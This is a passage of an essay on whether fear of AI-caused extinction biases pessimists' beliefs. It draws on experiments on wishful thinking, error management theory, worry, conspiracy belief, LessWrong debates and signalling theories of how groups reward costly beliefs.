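Earlier laboratory work gives the pessimists less support. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed experiments in which researchers gave people a reason to want an outcome and then asked what they expected. Typically, people learned how many cards in a pack were marked and whether a marked card would win or lose, then predicted whether they would draw one. In a 1953 experiment with students, 61% predicted a marked card when it would win them points, and 48% when it would lose them points. Across 12 samples of adults, the odds that people predicted an outcome were 2.26 times as high when they wanted it. If half of people would predict an outcome they didn't want, that ratio implies about 69% would predict it if they wanted it.

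The effect disappeared when researchers asked for a probability or a degree of confidence instead, with an average difference of 0.01 standard deviations across nine samples. Someone could predict that the winning card was coming and still know the odds. In five experiments with more realistic events, such as darts matches and trivia contests, preferences raised people's probability estimates by 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a small effect.

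AI pessimists such as Hinton often state their views as probabilities, so on this evidence their dread may have done little to lower their estimates. But a card player can calculate the probability of drawing a marked card, which leaves little room for desire to affect the estimate, and nobody can do the same for AI. Engelmann and colleagues also asked for confidence ratings in their first experiment, and found that fear shifted these about as much as it shifted the answers. They suggest that earlier researchers found weak effects because those researchers mostly studied gains. That is probably not the whole explanation, since players in some of the card games could also lose points.

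Krizan and Windschitl suggest that the effect of wishes on forecasts is also limited because people know that events may soon prove them wrong. This restraint is weaker for AI because many claims about extinction, hopeful or gloomy, have no date by which they could fail, although Coxon's warning about the end of the decade does.

Some apparent wishful thinking may also be an effect of attention. In *Predicting World Cup Results*, people who would win money if a certain football team won rated its chances higher than people who would win money if it lost. But people also rated a team's chances higher when the researchers drew attention to it with no money at stake. Krizan and Windschitl found something similar in their trivia experiment. People were too confident that their teammate would win on easy subjects, such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic on hard ones, such as baroque music,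 although the opponent faced the same questions. They seem to have thought mostly about the teammate. Someone who spends all day thinking about how AI could kill people may overrate that outcome for the same reason, even if they dread it.

Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed a more direct way for fear to cause pessimism. When people have a stake in an event, thinking about it agitates them, and on this theory they mistake the agitation for a sign that the event is likely. In four studies, including one with football fans, Vosgerau found that this made both good and bad events seem more probable than similar neutral ones. Fear of extinction could then make extinction seem more likely, the opposite of what the costly-belief reply needs. But according to FORRT's *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, an entry in a database of replications, de Molière and Harris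 could not reproduce the finding in 2016, and their combined analysis favoured no effect.

### The lion

Scott Alexander gives a more general reason to doubt that people simply avoid unpleasant beliefs, in Astral Codex Ten's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. If a traveller goes to a country full of lions and a lion mauls him, his brain should make him less likely to plan such a trip again. But recognising a lion is also unpleasant, since he has to panic and run. If his eyesight worked in the same way as his planning, he would gradually learn to stop recognising lions, and one would eat him. People do recognise lions, so unpleasantness cannot be the only thing that determines what they believe.

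Fear could still have some influence. Alexander imagines a large yellowish blob at the edge of the traveller's vision. The traveller has to turn his head to find out whether it is a lion, and because turning his head is an action, he could learn not to do it. Alexander expects that most people would look, but he compares the traveller to people who suspect that they are behind on their taxes and can't bear to open their budgeting software. He speculates that thinking about taxes or politics relies partly on the brain systems that learn from reward. Even if these systems contributed only 5% of that thinking, they could teach someone not to check whether he had paid, though they could not convince him that he had.

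The account of the brain is conjecture, but the distinction between not checking and believing something false fits the Huntington's study well. Most participants avoided the test, yet those with few symptoms did not convince themselves they were safe. Similarly, the people Meindertsma meets who stop thinking about AI risk early have not decided that AI is safe, and may never decide either way.

Lions also differ from AI in that a traveller who wrongly dismisses a lion finds out within seconds, and natural selection had a long time to remove people who made that mistake. Nobody has had comparable practice with human extinction. The lion example therefore gives less reason to trust people's judgement of a remote danger, whether they are calm or terrified.

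### A danger years away

In one respect, AI should produce more wishful thinking than the tilted patches did, because the effect was larger when patterns were harder to read, and the evidence about future AI is much harder to read than any of them. But ambiguity makes other kinds of motivated reasoning easier too. Engelmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which people used unclear evidence to justify selfish choices. Vague evidence about AI could therefore allow an ambitious person to exaggerate the danger, as well as allowing a frightened person to dismiss it.

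A longer wait for a feared outcome could weaken or strengthen wishful thinking. A shock that may come within eight seconds is hard to ignore, whereas a distant danger may at first cause little anxiety for wishful thinking to relieve, as Meindertsma found. But once dread sets in, it can last far longer than eight seconds, which gives a person more reason to escape it. Engelmann and colleagues leave open how the length of the wait affects wishful thinking.

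The experiments also leave open what happens when people can do something about the threat. Participants could not prevent a shock, so self-deception could bring them only comfort, and it could cost them money. Many AI pessimists believe that they can help to prevent a catastrophe, which gives them a practical reason to see the danger clearly. Working on it may also relieve some of their fear.

In an earlier version of the paper, Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly by comparing people's wishful thinking in the experiments with their beliefs about the world. People who showed more wishful thinking were somewhat more likely to believe in an afterlife, though the evidence was only suggestive. They were no less worried about climate change, which is much more like AI catastrophe than an electric shock is. Worry about climate change also depends on politics, which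 could hide a small effect. Still, if a tendency to misread threatening patterns made people complacent about distant dangers in general, these people should have been less worried about climate change.

Participants also varied widely around these averages. Those who showed more wishful thinking in one half of the trials tended to show more in the other, with a correlation of around 0.5, and some consistently leaned towards the threatening answer. People who habitually expect the worst to avoid disappointment showed somewhat less wishful thinking. AI pessimists are a small, self-selected group and may include unusually many such people, so an average gap of 8 points among volunteers does not show which way fear pushes Yudkowsky or Coxon.

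The evidence therefore supports the premise more strongly for the public than for the pessimists. Fear probably keeps many people from looking closely at AI risk, and may make some who do look a little too hopeful. But the effect is too weak and variable to show that the people who became convinced of the risk had to overcome a strong bias against believing in it.

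## How can someone be motivated to believe what they hope is false?

A person can sincerely hope that AI turns out to be harmless and still stand to lose something by finding out that it is. Some possible losses, such as friends or a salary, depend on other people. But philosophers and psychologists also describe motives that would affect a pessimist who lived alone and never told anyone their views.

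### Two ways to be wrong

People who predict disaster often add that it would be a huge relief to be wrong. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, Violet Hour pointed out that there are two ways of being wrong. Pessimists surely want their forecast to fail while still looking reasonable for its time, but it is much less clear that they want to learn it was unreasonable from the start.

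Suppose Maya, an engineer, says in 2026 that AI will probably kill everyone by 2040. She gives up her career to campaign against it and persuades her brother not to have children. In one future, researchers find a way to make AI reliably safe in 2031. Nobody could have foreseen this, so Maya's fear was reasonable at the time, and she can celebrate with a clear conscience. In another future, AI was never very dangerous. A colleague shows Maya in 2031 that one step of her argument didn't follow, and that anyone who checked it in 2026 would have noticed. Everyone survives in both futures, and Maya prefers either to extinction. But in the second she also learns that she and her brother gave up a great deal because of a mistake she could have caught.

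Maya therefore has a reason to resist her colleague's criticism. Resisting it doesn't conflict with her wish to survive, because accepting it would not make AI any safer. She is sincere when she says she would love to be wrong about the danger, but the prospect of having been foolish could still bias her.

Violet Hour expects this to be most painful for people who pride themselves on thinking carefully or on belonging to an unusually good community. Good news about AI might also mean their projects were less worthwhile than they thought.

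The good news that pessimists welcome is often the kind that is easier to accept. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote a widely read forecast called AI 2027 after leaving OpenAI, joined a discussion of *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025), a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI pessimists. He said that he now expected powerful AI about a year later than he had before, and that the change had been "really nice, psychologically". But he could move the date without deciding that he had reasoned badly. Yudkowsky's early change of mind is better evidence of openness, because he had to admit that he had been wrong to assume superintelligence would automatically go well. Still, that admission made his subject more important, whereas admitting now that the danger was never serious would make two decades of work look unnecessary.

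Violet Hour says that there are plenty of incentives to believe rosier conclusions, and does not claim that pessimists reason worse than other people. An optimist who has spent years calling the danger absurd would also hate to discover that he had reasoned badly. The wish to avoid that discovery also cannot explain how anyone became a pessimist, since people must make a forecast before they can want to defend it.

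### The jealous husband

In *When Are We Self-Deceived?* (2012), the philosopher Alfred Mele describes a motive that could produce the belief. He calls self-deception "straight" when people wrongly believe what they want to be true, and "twisted" when they wrongly believe what they want to be false. In his example of the twisted kind, an insecure, jealous husband believes on thin evidence that his wife is having an affair. He wants her to be faithful and has no hidden wish to catch her cheating.

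Mele explains the husband's belief with a theory from the psychologists Friedrich, Trope and Liberman. On this theory, people who test an everyday hypothesis are mainly trying to avoid mistakes with bad consequences. They stop looking for evidence once they are confident enough, and how confident they need to be depends on how much they would mind being wrong and how much effort more checking would take.

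A relaxed husband might need to be 95% sure of an affair before he believed in it, but only 60% sure that his wife was faithful before he dropped the subject. A jealous husband might have these thresholds the other way round. Suppose each man's wife comes home late with a vague excuse. The relaxed man thinks of an innocent explanation, becomes 60% confident that nothing is wrong and stops. The jealous man would need to be 95% confident to stop there, so he searches his wife's phone until an ambiguous message makes him 60% confident of an affair. His fear may also make suspicious details stand out and lead him to read neutral ones as suspicious. He can do all this without intending to, or even realising that his search is one-sided.

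The husband is quick to suspect his wife because he cares about the marriage. If he wrongly trusts her, he may lose his chance to do something about a rival. So the same concern makes him hope that she is faithful and readily believe that she isn't. Similarly, a mother's love for her children makes her want AI to be safe, and it may also make her dread wrongly dismissing the danger. If so, "I hope I'm wrong" is no evidence against motivated reasoning, because caring more strengthens both the hope and the bias.

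The idea that people can be motivated to exaggerate a danger seems to conflict with the experiments of Engelmann and colleagues, in which fear made people underestimate danger. But their volunteers could do nothing about the threat, unlike people who campaign against AI. People may tend to deny threats they cannot affect and exaggerate threats they can, although those experiments did not test this.

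Mele offers a plausible mechanism, but not an estimate of how often it operates. He describes the husband's psychology only as "conceivable". Few people would notice such a process in themselves, though Violet Hour comes close in a separate post about whether highly advanced AI would cause human extinction. It multiplies three rough probabilities:

- 98% that people would build superhuman AI that pursues goals
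- 7% that those goals would mean extinction if the AI achieved them
- 83% that the AI would be able to achieve them

The result is about 6%. But Violet Hour suspects that the last figure may partly reflect a wish to avoid the hubris of declaring that such an AI couldn't kill everyone and being wrong. If the figure without that worry were 50%, the result would fall to about 3%. Violet Hour warns readers not to take the numbers seriously, but they illustrate how fear of one particular mistake could raise someone's estimate of doom even if they don't want it to happen.

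A similar bias can affect which evidence people find. Mele imagines Betty, a campaign worker who hopes that her candidate is not sexist. She studies his voting record and asks her colleagues about him, but misses obvious signs that he is. The evidence she finds may really favour him. Similarly, a pessimist who reads mostly alarming papers could reason faultlessly from one-sided evidence, and an outsider who checked only the reasoning would notice nothing wrong.

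By Mele's definition, people are self-deceived in believing something only if it is false. Critics who call AI pessimists self-deceived are therefore assuming there will be no catastrophe, which is the point in dispute. They can avoid this by saying only that a motive has biased how pessimists treat the evidence. Mele accepts that such a bias sometimes leads people to a belief that happens to be true. He also allows that someone can form a belief without fault and deceive themselves later to keep it, as Maya might.

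### Bias or prudence?

Leaning towards the more frightening conclusion can be useful. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) develops an evolutionary account called error management theory. According to this theory, where people had to make uncertain judgements and one kind of mistake was more harmful than the other over evolutionary history, natural selection should have favoured a bias towards the less harmful mistake. Johnson and colleagues (2013) give the example of people who sometimes mistake a stick for a snake, which does no harm, but rarely mistake a snake for a stick, which could kill them.

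Suppose that a walker sees a long, thin shape on the path. Let p be the probability that it is a snake, F the cost of jumping back from a stick, and M the cost of treading on a snake. The walker should jump if staying put has the higher expected cost:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If a bite is 999 times as bad as a needless jump, he should jump whenever the chance of a snake is above 1 in 1,000. He may jump back from hundreds of sticks, and be right to do so every time, without having to believe that any of them is a snake.

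McKay and Efferson emphasise this difference between biased behaviour and biased belief. They think error management theory's new claim is that people avoid costly mistakes partly by holding beliefs that depart systematically from the evidence. The claim depends on the human mind being limited, because an ideal reasoner could keep an accurate estimate of p and still act cautiously.

The same difference separates prudence from bias about AI. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can be prudent to support expensive precautions, because the loss would be so large. They would be biased if their evidence supported 5% but they believed 20% because overestimating felt safer. Suppose extinction would be a loss of 1,000 units. At 5%, it would be worth giving up as many as 50 units to remove the risk. At 20%, giving up 200 would seem worthwhile, but only because this person had counted how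 bad extinction would be twice, once in the 1,000 units and again in the probability. Anyone who relied on their forecast would unknowingly repeat the mistake.

High stakes can also justify more checking. A pharmacist should take more care over a dose of morphine than one of vitamin C, and if she can't read the prescription, she should withhold judgement until she has called the doctor. But the danger of morphine is not evidence of which dose the doctor meant. Similarly, the jealous husband's fear might have justified asking his wife a few more questions, but not concluding that she was having an affair.

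False alarms about AI also do more harm than a needless jump on a woodland path. They can end people's careers and might delay medical advances that would save many lives. Even so, the loss from extinction is so great that, under the formula, precautions are justified even at tiny probabilities, and the same is true of almost any imaginable threat to humanity. Whether AI deserves special concern therefore depends heavily on the probability p, the number a bias would distort.

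Error management theory is strongest for dangers that people's ancestors faced repeatedly, and superintelligence was not one of them. The theory also predicts too much optimism wherever mistaken hope used to do less harm than mistaken pessimism, as the title of Haselton and Nettle's article, "The Paranoid Optimist," suggests. It is therefore plausible that people have an inborn tendency to overestimate the danger of AI, but the theory alone cannot establish that they do.

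### Preparing for the worst

Expecting a disaster can also help people manage their feelings. In the 1980s, the psychologists Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor described defensive pessimism, in which people who usually do well set themselves low expectations before a test and think through what could go wrong. Their anxiety then leads them to prepare. Norem and Cantor found that defensive pessimists did worse on a task if an experimenter first assured them that they would do well.

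If some AI safety researchers use pessimism to motivate themselves, they may distrust good news because it threatens their motivation. But Norem and Cantor's students were pessimistic about their own results, which they could improve by preparing. A single researcher has far less influence over whether humanity survives, so the same pessimism would achieve less.

People also brace themselves for bad news. In the 1990s, James Shepperd and his colleagues found that students lowered their predictions of their own exam marks as the time to learn them approached. A low prediction protects a student from disappointment, and does so best just before the result. This explanation fits AI pessimism poorly, because most forecasts of extinction have no set date when people will learn the outcome. Expecting extinction also can't reduce disappointment when it happens, because nobody would be left to feel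 it.

The contrast-avoidance model of worry, which Michelle Newman and Sandra Llera proposed in 2011, fits better. According to the model, people with generalised anxiety disorder, who worry excessively about many things, are especially sensitive to sudden drops in mood. They worry to keep their mood low, so that bad news can't make them feel much worse.

Llera and Newman (2014), in *Rethinking the role of worry in generalized anxiety disorder*, tested this on 48 people with the disorder and 47 people without anxiety. Participants worried, relaxed or did a neutral task before watching frightening, sad and funny film clips. The researchers recorded how participants said they felt and measured their skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal. Worrying made people feel worse immediately, and they continued to feel bad during the unpleasant clips. People who had relaxed or done the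 neutral task started in a better mood, but it worsened sharply when those clips came on. The anxious participants said that worrying had helped them cope better than the alternatives, while the others said the opposite.

On a ten-point scale of distress, a worrier might spend the whole afternoon at 6, while a relaxed person stays at 2 except for a few minutes at 7 after hearing bad news. The worrier suffers far more in total but avoids the sudden five-point jump.

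The costly-belief reply treats dread only as a drawback of AI pessimism. But for people like the anxious participants, steady dread could also be what makes the belief attractive, because it softens the shocks they want to avoid. Companies keep announcing AI systems that can do things people thought were years away, and each announcement will be less of a shock to someone who already expects the worst.

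*The Effects of Worry in Daily Life* provides some evidence for the model outside the laboratory. Researchers prompted 31 people with the disorder and 37 without it to report their worry and mood ten times a day for eight days. *Validation of the Chinese version of the Contrast Avoidance Questionnaires* describes a related trait, discomfort with lasting calm but not with brief pleasure. A person with this trait might not welcome a convincing argument that AI is safe, because it would leave them calm for years and exposed to a nasty surprise.

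However, these researchers studied worry, and people can worry constantly about something they consider very unlikely. The participants without anxiety found worrying unhelpful, and Greenberg's survey found few clinical anxiety disorders among people who work on threats to humanity and similar problems. Contrast avoidance therefore probably explains the pessimism of only a small minority of them.

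### Relief that does not come

A belief that someone adopts to feel better may make them feel worse. Conspiracy theories, for example, are frightening, yet many psychologists think anxious people turn to them for an explanation and a sense of security. Researchers in Germany tested this during the COVID-19 pandemic. They questioned 405 people every two weeks in March and April 2020, and another 1,012 every four months from May 2020 to May 2021, although many dropped out.

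In both groups, people who were more anxious in general believed more strongly in conspiracies, with correlations of 0.29 and 0.26. To find out which came first, the researchers looked at what followed when a person's anxiety or belief rose above that person's usual level.

Believing more in conspiracies brought no relief. In the first group, people whose belief had risen were more anxious two weeks later, felt in more danger, and found uncertainty harder to bear. In the second group, these feelings did not change after belief rose.

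The evidence that people had been looking for relief was weaker. Increases in anxiety did not predict later increases in conspiracy belief in either group. Greater discomfort with uncertainty predicted them only slightly, and only in the second group. *Do Stress, Depression, and Anxiety Lead to Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories?* reports similarly weak results from 970 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, who answered seven monthly surveys. The researchers had registered 15 hypotheses in advance and found support for one, that anxiety slightly increases later belief. They found no sign that the belief caused distress.

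Granados Samayoa, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Is there anything good about conspiracy beliefs?*, argue that most earlier researchers missed a benefit. Hardship can make people both unhappy and more inclined to blame a conspiracy, which may hide any good the belief does them. They therefore adjusted for economic hardship and for a general tendency to believe in conspiracies. After these adjustments, people who believed more strongly in COVID-19 conspiracies reported less stress and, in a second study, more contentment later on, though this link weakened with time. They acknowledge that such a correlation cannot prove that the belief improved anyone's mood.

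AI pessimism is not a conspiracy theory, and these findings have no bearing on whether it is true. They matter because the costly-belief reply infers people's motives from how things turned out for them. A gambler can lose every week and still be gambling to win, and a pessimist might have wanted the security of a definite answer about the future but got only sleepless nights. Misery is therefore weaker evidence of honest reasoning than it first appears. But this argument works only if pessimists were looking for comfort, and even for conspiracy theorists the evidence of that is weak.

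### Older pain

Valentine, a long-standing member of LessWrong, thinks some people's terror of AI began as pain that had nothing to do with AI. He first argued this there in 2022, drawing on his own experience. His fear was worst in 2015 and 2016, when even how an organisation handled rubbish at its workshops seemed to him to affect whether humanity would survive.

He compared the fear to alcoholism. Someone who drinks to escape an unbearable feeling does nothing about its cause, so the feeling returns and they drink again. In his view, people can use endless thinking about AI in the same way. As evidence, he said that a racing heart prepares a person to fight or run within minutes, but nothing anyone does in the next few minutes will stop AI. He concluded that people whose hearts race at the thought of AI are not seeing their situation accurately. He advised them to notice what they felt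 in their bodies, a little at a time, before trying to solve the problem.

In 2025, Valentine gave a gentler, more specific account. He supposed that many clever people had suffered before they could speak, perhaps because nobody held them as babies. They can't remember the cause, so the pain affects how they see the whole world. Describing the end of the world, he thought, lets them express how bad they feel. When others agree that it is terrifying, they feel heard but not comforted, so they describe it as even worse. Valentine's father thought, more simply, that people who can't face their own deaths turn plausible problems into apocalypses.

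Valentine says he is not sure any of this is happening. The most persuasive part of his case is a memory from a retreat, probably in 2015. He was explaining to a facilitator that humanity was ignoring its real problems when the man said Valentine seemed upset and offered him a hug. Valentine started to cry. He still thought his ideas were sensible, but realised he had also just been unhappy.

A reader suggested that people may have a more mundane motive, because believing the world is doomed gives them an excuse not to wash the dishes or clean their bedrooms. This temptation is easy to recognise, and it doesn't require a hidden injury in infancy. But it is a less convincing explanation for people who work long hours to prevent a catastrophe.

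Some readers of the 2022 post recognised themselves in it. One said it would once have been tremendously good advice for them, and that they still thought AI might kill everyone. Another reader had felt nothing of the kind, "Not even a little", but still believed AI would probably wipe out humanity. A third agreed with the second and added that they would much rather build new things than prevent disasters. If these reports are accurate, people can become pessimists without the pain Valentine describes. He could answer that these readers have the pain but fail to notice it, since he had warned that people often go blank when they look for it. But if he explains the reports that way, no reader's report could count against his view.

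Another reader complained that the diagnosis would fit anything anyone cares about, including a baseball team. If a fan protested that he simply loved baseball, Valentine could attribute the protest to the addiction. This is a fair objection to using the theory against a particular person, but the theory could still be true of some people, and Valentine might help those who recognise themselves in it.

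One reader gave a good counterexample to the argument from the body. Suppose someone is locked in a room and will die of thirst in a few days unless they find the five-digit code that opens the door. At one second per attempt, trying all 100,000 codes would take almost 28 hours. No single minute decides whether they live, but the danger is real. Another reader replied that panic would not help in that room either. That is true, but it supports only Valentine's advice to calm down, not the claim that the fear comes from somewhere else.

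The 2025 version has a further problem, because many people who warn about AI have no connection with LessWrong. One reader found it implausible that most of the accomplished researchers among them had a childhood trauma that distorted their judgement of AI but not of other subjects. The theory more plausibly explains why one person who puts the risk at 10% cries about it while another who gives the same estimate sleeps well.

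Valentine mostly applies it this way himself. He calls the concern about AI real and the logic behind it partly sound, and he preordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The desperate tone strikes him as suspicious. But he also thinks that people in this state may not see the danger objectively, and that the emotional problem is harder to notice because the danger is real. People dismiss anyone who raises the problem, because doing so seems to belittle the danger.

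Valentine proposed that if the situation in January 2028 felt much as it had in mid-2025, pessimists should stop and consider whether distress was driving their talk of doom. AI has advanced so quickly since mid-2025 that this condition is unlikely to hold. Readers pointed out that most people who expect powerful AI soon had 2032 to 2037 in mind, and that an uneventful 2028 would be evidence about when such AI will arrive but would be little evidence of how dangerous it will be. Valentine replied that he wanted to know what people would observe if distress were the cause of the pessimism. He suggested that forecasts of AI's arrival would keep turning out too early, but he thought this would be a slow and noisy way to find out.

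## Why would a group reward beliefs that cost its members something?

Valentine looked for the source of people's terror of AI in their own old pain. The philosopher Daniel Williams thinks such inward explanations are largely mistaken as a general account of irrational belief. In *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (Cardiff University, 2022), he instead traces many bad beliefs to social incentives. If he is right, someone might hold a frightening and unpopular belief because certain people treat its holders well. This is the belonging account, on which membership, identity or standing can make up for the drawbacks of holding a belief.

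### How company changes a belief

Williams calls a belief socially adaptive when someone forms it partly because of how other people will treat those who hold it. Suppose that Nadia, an accountant, moves to a fishing town where nearly everyone blames a wind farm for the shrinking catch. The evidence is mixed. Her neighbours infer what she thinks from what she says and which petitions she signs. They invite her to things when she blames the wind farm and go quiet when she raises doubts. She comes to expect this without putting it into words. She starts to read articles defending the wind farm more critically than articles attacking it, and after a year she sincerely blames it.

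Nadia never decides to fit in. In *Socially adaptive belief* (2021), Williams describes the expectations behind such beliefs as unconscious. If someone asked Nadia for her reasons, she would talk about fish rather than about fitting in.

The process works best when being wrong does the believer little harm. Nadia doesn't fish and her opinion won't affect where the turbines go, so she loses nothing by being wrong, while her neighbours' company matters to her every day. Williams makes the same point about climate change in an interview summarised in Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*. One person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but it can greatly affect how that person gets on with friends. Other mistakes do more harm. Eric Funkhouser, another philosopher who works on the social uses of belief, points out in Cardiff University's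 *Thoughts for Sale* that scepticism about Covid may help someone among fellow sceptics but harms them if it leads them to refuse the vaccine.

How much a mistaken belief in AI doom harms the believer depends on whether they act on it. Whether a software tester believes that AI will kill everyone has almost no effect on whether it does, so being wrong does the tester little harm as long as they only talk about it. The harm is much greater if they resign or decide against having children because of the belief. Williams's theory therefore explains people who only talk about their pessimism more easily than people like Coxon, for whom the social rewards would have to be much larger.

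There is also a limit to what a group can lead its members to believe. People can reason their way only to beliefs for which they can find plausible-sounding support, which Williams calls a rationalisation constraint. Nadia could not have persuaded herself that the wind farm was eating the fish, because she would have found nothing to support the idea. Clever people can find more such support. Williams says that in the United States, people's intelligence and scientific literacy predict hardly anything about their views on climate change, while their party predicts a great deal, and that the most intelligent people are the most polarised. The intelligence of many AI pessimists, like that of their critics, is therefore a poor defence against the belonging account.

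### Badges and burnt bridges

Nadia's neighbours reward her for agreeing with them, but her belief costs her nothing. Funkhouser and Williams use signals to explain why a group might prefer a belief that does cost its holder something.

*Evolutionary psychology, learning, and belief signaling* (Funkhouser 2021) repeats Funkhouser's 2017 definition of a signal as something that evolution, culture or learning has shaped to give a receiver information and so change what the receiver does. A football scarf signals which team someone supports. A regional accent may reveal the same thing, but it is only a cue, because nobody acquired it for that purpose. If most people who expect AI to cause human extinction belong to a few overlapping communities, the belief reveals membership whatever its cause. To call it a signal, a critic must also show that people hold it partly because it reveals membership.

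A group learns very little about people's loyalty from a belief that everyone finds sensible. Suppose that 1,000 people apply to join a club and 100 of them would be loyal members. Loyal applicants adopt whatever belief the club favours. If the belief is that smoking causes cancer, perhaps 810 of the other 900 hold it too. Only 11% of the 910 believers are then loyal, barely more than the 10% among all applicants. If the belief is that the club's founder can talk to the dead, perhaps only 9 of the other 900 hold it, so 100 of the 109 believers, or 92%, are loyal. The LessWrong post *religious dogma as group identity* argues that sensible ideas make bad markers of membership because they spread easily and turn up independently in many places.

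By this reasoning, mild worry about AI is now a poor signal of group membership, because many AI researchers and most American liberals share it. Near-certainty that everyone will die within a few years is still rare enough to distinguish someone. If pessimists were using their belief to signal membership, the most committed of them should move to more extreme claims as milder ones become common.

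But rarity alone doesn't show commitment. A secret password is rare, but anyone who overhears it can use it to join the group and leave the next day. In *Signalling, commitment, and strategic absurdities*, Williams proposes that groups often embrace beliefs because outsiders find them absurd. Professing such a belief damages a person's standing with outsiders, which makes the person more dependent on the group.

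Ravi, for example, belongs to a group that gives its ordinary members friendship and help worth $50 a week. Members it trusts get $80 worth, because it can share money and secrets with them. Ravi could get $60 a week by leaving. The group knows this, so it expects him to go and doesn't trust him. He then announces publicly that the founder talks to the dead. His old friends laugh at him, and an employer who was thinking of hiring him loses interest, so leaving is now worth only $30 a week. The group can see that he will stay, so it begins to trust him. Ravi now gets $80 a week, $20 more than he could have had by leaving at the start.

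Like Tom with his better-paid nonprofit job, Ravi could sincerely complain about the ridicule and still be better off.

The content of such a belief may hardly matter. *The origin and function of arbitrary signals*, a 2024 paper, models two opposed groups. In its account, a false statement wins a person approval from one group and loses them the other's respect. The statement needs no connection to the groups' dispute, as long as people already use it as a mark of one side. Petersen (2020), in *Evolutionary Psychology of Conflict and Functions of Falsehood*, suggests that content matters more, because a history of conflict has given people motives to spread stories that rouse their own side and focus its attention on the same thing, as well as stories that show commitment. A warning of extinction would rouse people much more than a claim about the founder and the dead.

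Sacrifice can also earn the trust of outsiders. In experiments reported in *Costly signaling increases trust, even across religious affiliations* (2015), people placed more trust in those who made displays of faith that involved sacrifice, even when the faith was not their own. A Christian may think Muslims are wrong about God and still trust one who fasts. Similarly, someone who gives up money for AI pessimism may gain respect from people who reject the belief, as well as from those who share it. That respect would be another benefit to weigh against the lost money, but it would not fit Williams's mechanism, which depends on damaging relations with outsiders.

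### Strict churches

The economist Laurence Iannaccone developed the best-known explanation of how a sacrifice can benefit the people who make it. In 1992 he asked why churches that forbid harmless pleasures or demand odd clothing can thrive. He argued that members produce most of what a church offers, including the singing, the company and the help in a crisis. People can enjoy these while contributing little, and the church can't easily identify those who do.

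Suppose a church has six keen members and four half-hearted ones. The keen members each give it eight hours a week because they think God wants them to, and the half-hearted members give one hour each. Every member gets $10 worth of benefit for each hour the average member gives, and loses $4 worth of leisure for each hour they give themselves. The average is 5.2 hours, so everyone gets $52 worth of benefit a week. The church then requires its members to wear strange clothes. For keen members, who spend most of their free time with one another, this is only as bad as losing $15 a week. For half-hearted members, who live mostly among outsiders who laugh at them, it is as bad as losing $80 a week. Three of the half-hearted members leave at once, and the fourth considers staying.

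| Weekly effect on one member | Keen, before the rule | Half-hearted, before the rule | Keen, after all four leave | Half-hearted, if the only one to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from the church | +$52 | +$52 | +$80 | +$70 |
| Leisure given up | −$32 | −$4 | −$32 | −$4 |
| Strange clothes | $0 | $0 | −$15 | −$80 |
| Total | $20 | $48 | $33 | −$14 |

The fourth leaves too. Each keen member is then $13 a week better off than before the rule, even though the clothes are useless and everyone who wears them dislikes them.

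The rule would fail if it cost everyone the same, because it must cost keen members less than $28 a week to help them and must cost the last half-hearted member more than $66 to drive him out. The clothes work because they are much harder to wear for someone who still lives partly outside the group. In *Why aren't we all hutterites*, named after a Christian group whose members share their property, the anthropologist Richard Sosis examined how demanding a ritual has to be to keep half-hearted people out.

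Iannaccone also expected the clothes to change some people's behaviour. A half-hearted member who stays will enjoy evenings among outsiders less and may spend more evenings at church. Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008) quotes his conclusion that the "seductive middle-ground is eliminated", meaning that people have to either commit themselves or leave.

He applied the model to political parties, fraternities and families as well as churches. It could also fit a campaign against AI, whose members produce the company and encouragement that they enjoy. A person who is willing to tell colleagues that AI will probably kill them is unlikely to have joined just to enjoy what other members contribute. But the model is about what people do. It doesn't require the group's demands to change anyone's beliefs, since the keen members were keen already. To explain a motivated belief,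 one has to add Williams's claim that people unconsciously adopt beliefs that bring them such benefits.

Two sets of experiments suggest that sacrifice can separate more cooperative people from less cooperative ones even without religion. Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues had people divide money between a group fund and a private account, and let them join groups whose members earned less on their private accounts, which had much the same effect as the strange clothes. People who wanted to live off others' contributions tended to avoid these groups. Those who joined put more into the common fund, partly because keeping money had become less worthwhile. Lang and others (2023) ran four studies with 1,440 Americans, whose groups competed for resources. When people could choose to send a costly signal, those who did were more cooperative, and groups made up of them would have won most contests.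 When the researchers assigned people to send the signal, it had no such effect. In those studies, sending the signal revealed an existing willingness to cooperate but did not create it.

These results support the pessimists' claim that a voluntary sacrifice is good evidence of commitment. The sacrifice tells us less about where that commitment came from.

### Sacrifices that persuade

A sacrifice may also persuade the people who watch it. Henrich, in *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion*, begins with the problem that humans learn most of what they know from others, who may be lying. Prestigious people can mislead others especially easily, because people copy the opinions of the successful even on subjects unrelated to their success. Henrich proposes that natural selection led learners to protect themselves by paying attention to actions that would be a sacrifice for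 someone who did not believe what they were saying.

Suppose a stranger tells a thirsty village that an old well is safe. He gives up nothing by saying so. If he drinks a cupful himself, the villagers have a much better reason to believe him, because drinking would be stupid if he thought the well was poisoned. Henrich calls such an action an inferentially potent display, and researchers now usually call it a credibility-enhancing display. It need not hurt the person who performs it, since the stranger can enjoy the drink if he thinks the water is clean.

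When the stranger drinks from the well, the villagers learn that he believes the water is safe, not that it is safe. If it contains a poison that takes a month to work and he doesn't know it, watching him drink will persuade them just as much.

Henrich built a formal model to find out what happens when many people learn in this way. A leader believes something and makes a sacrifice for it. Onlookers take the belief more seriously than if the leader had only stated it, and some adopt it. The same sacrifice then seems worthwhile to these new believers, so they make it too, and their children grow up watching them. The model shows that, under some conditions, the combination of belief and sacrifice is stable even though the practice harms each person who performs it and would die out without the belief. This process works the same way whether or not the belief is true. Henrich adds that groups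 compete, so the combinations that spread furthest should be those that make members cooperate.

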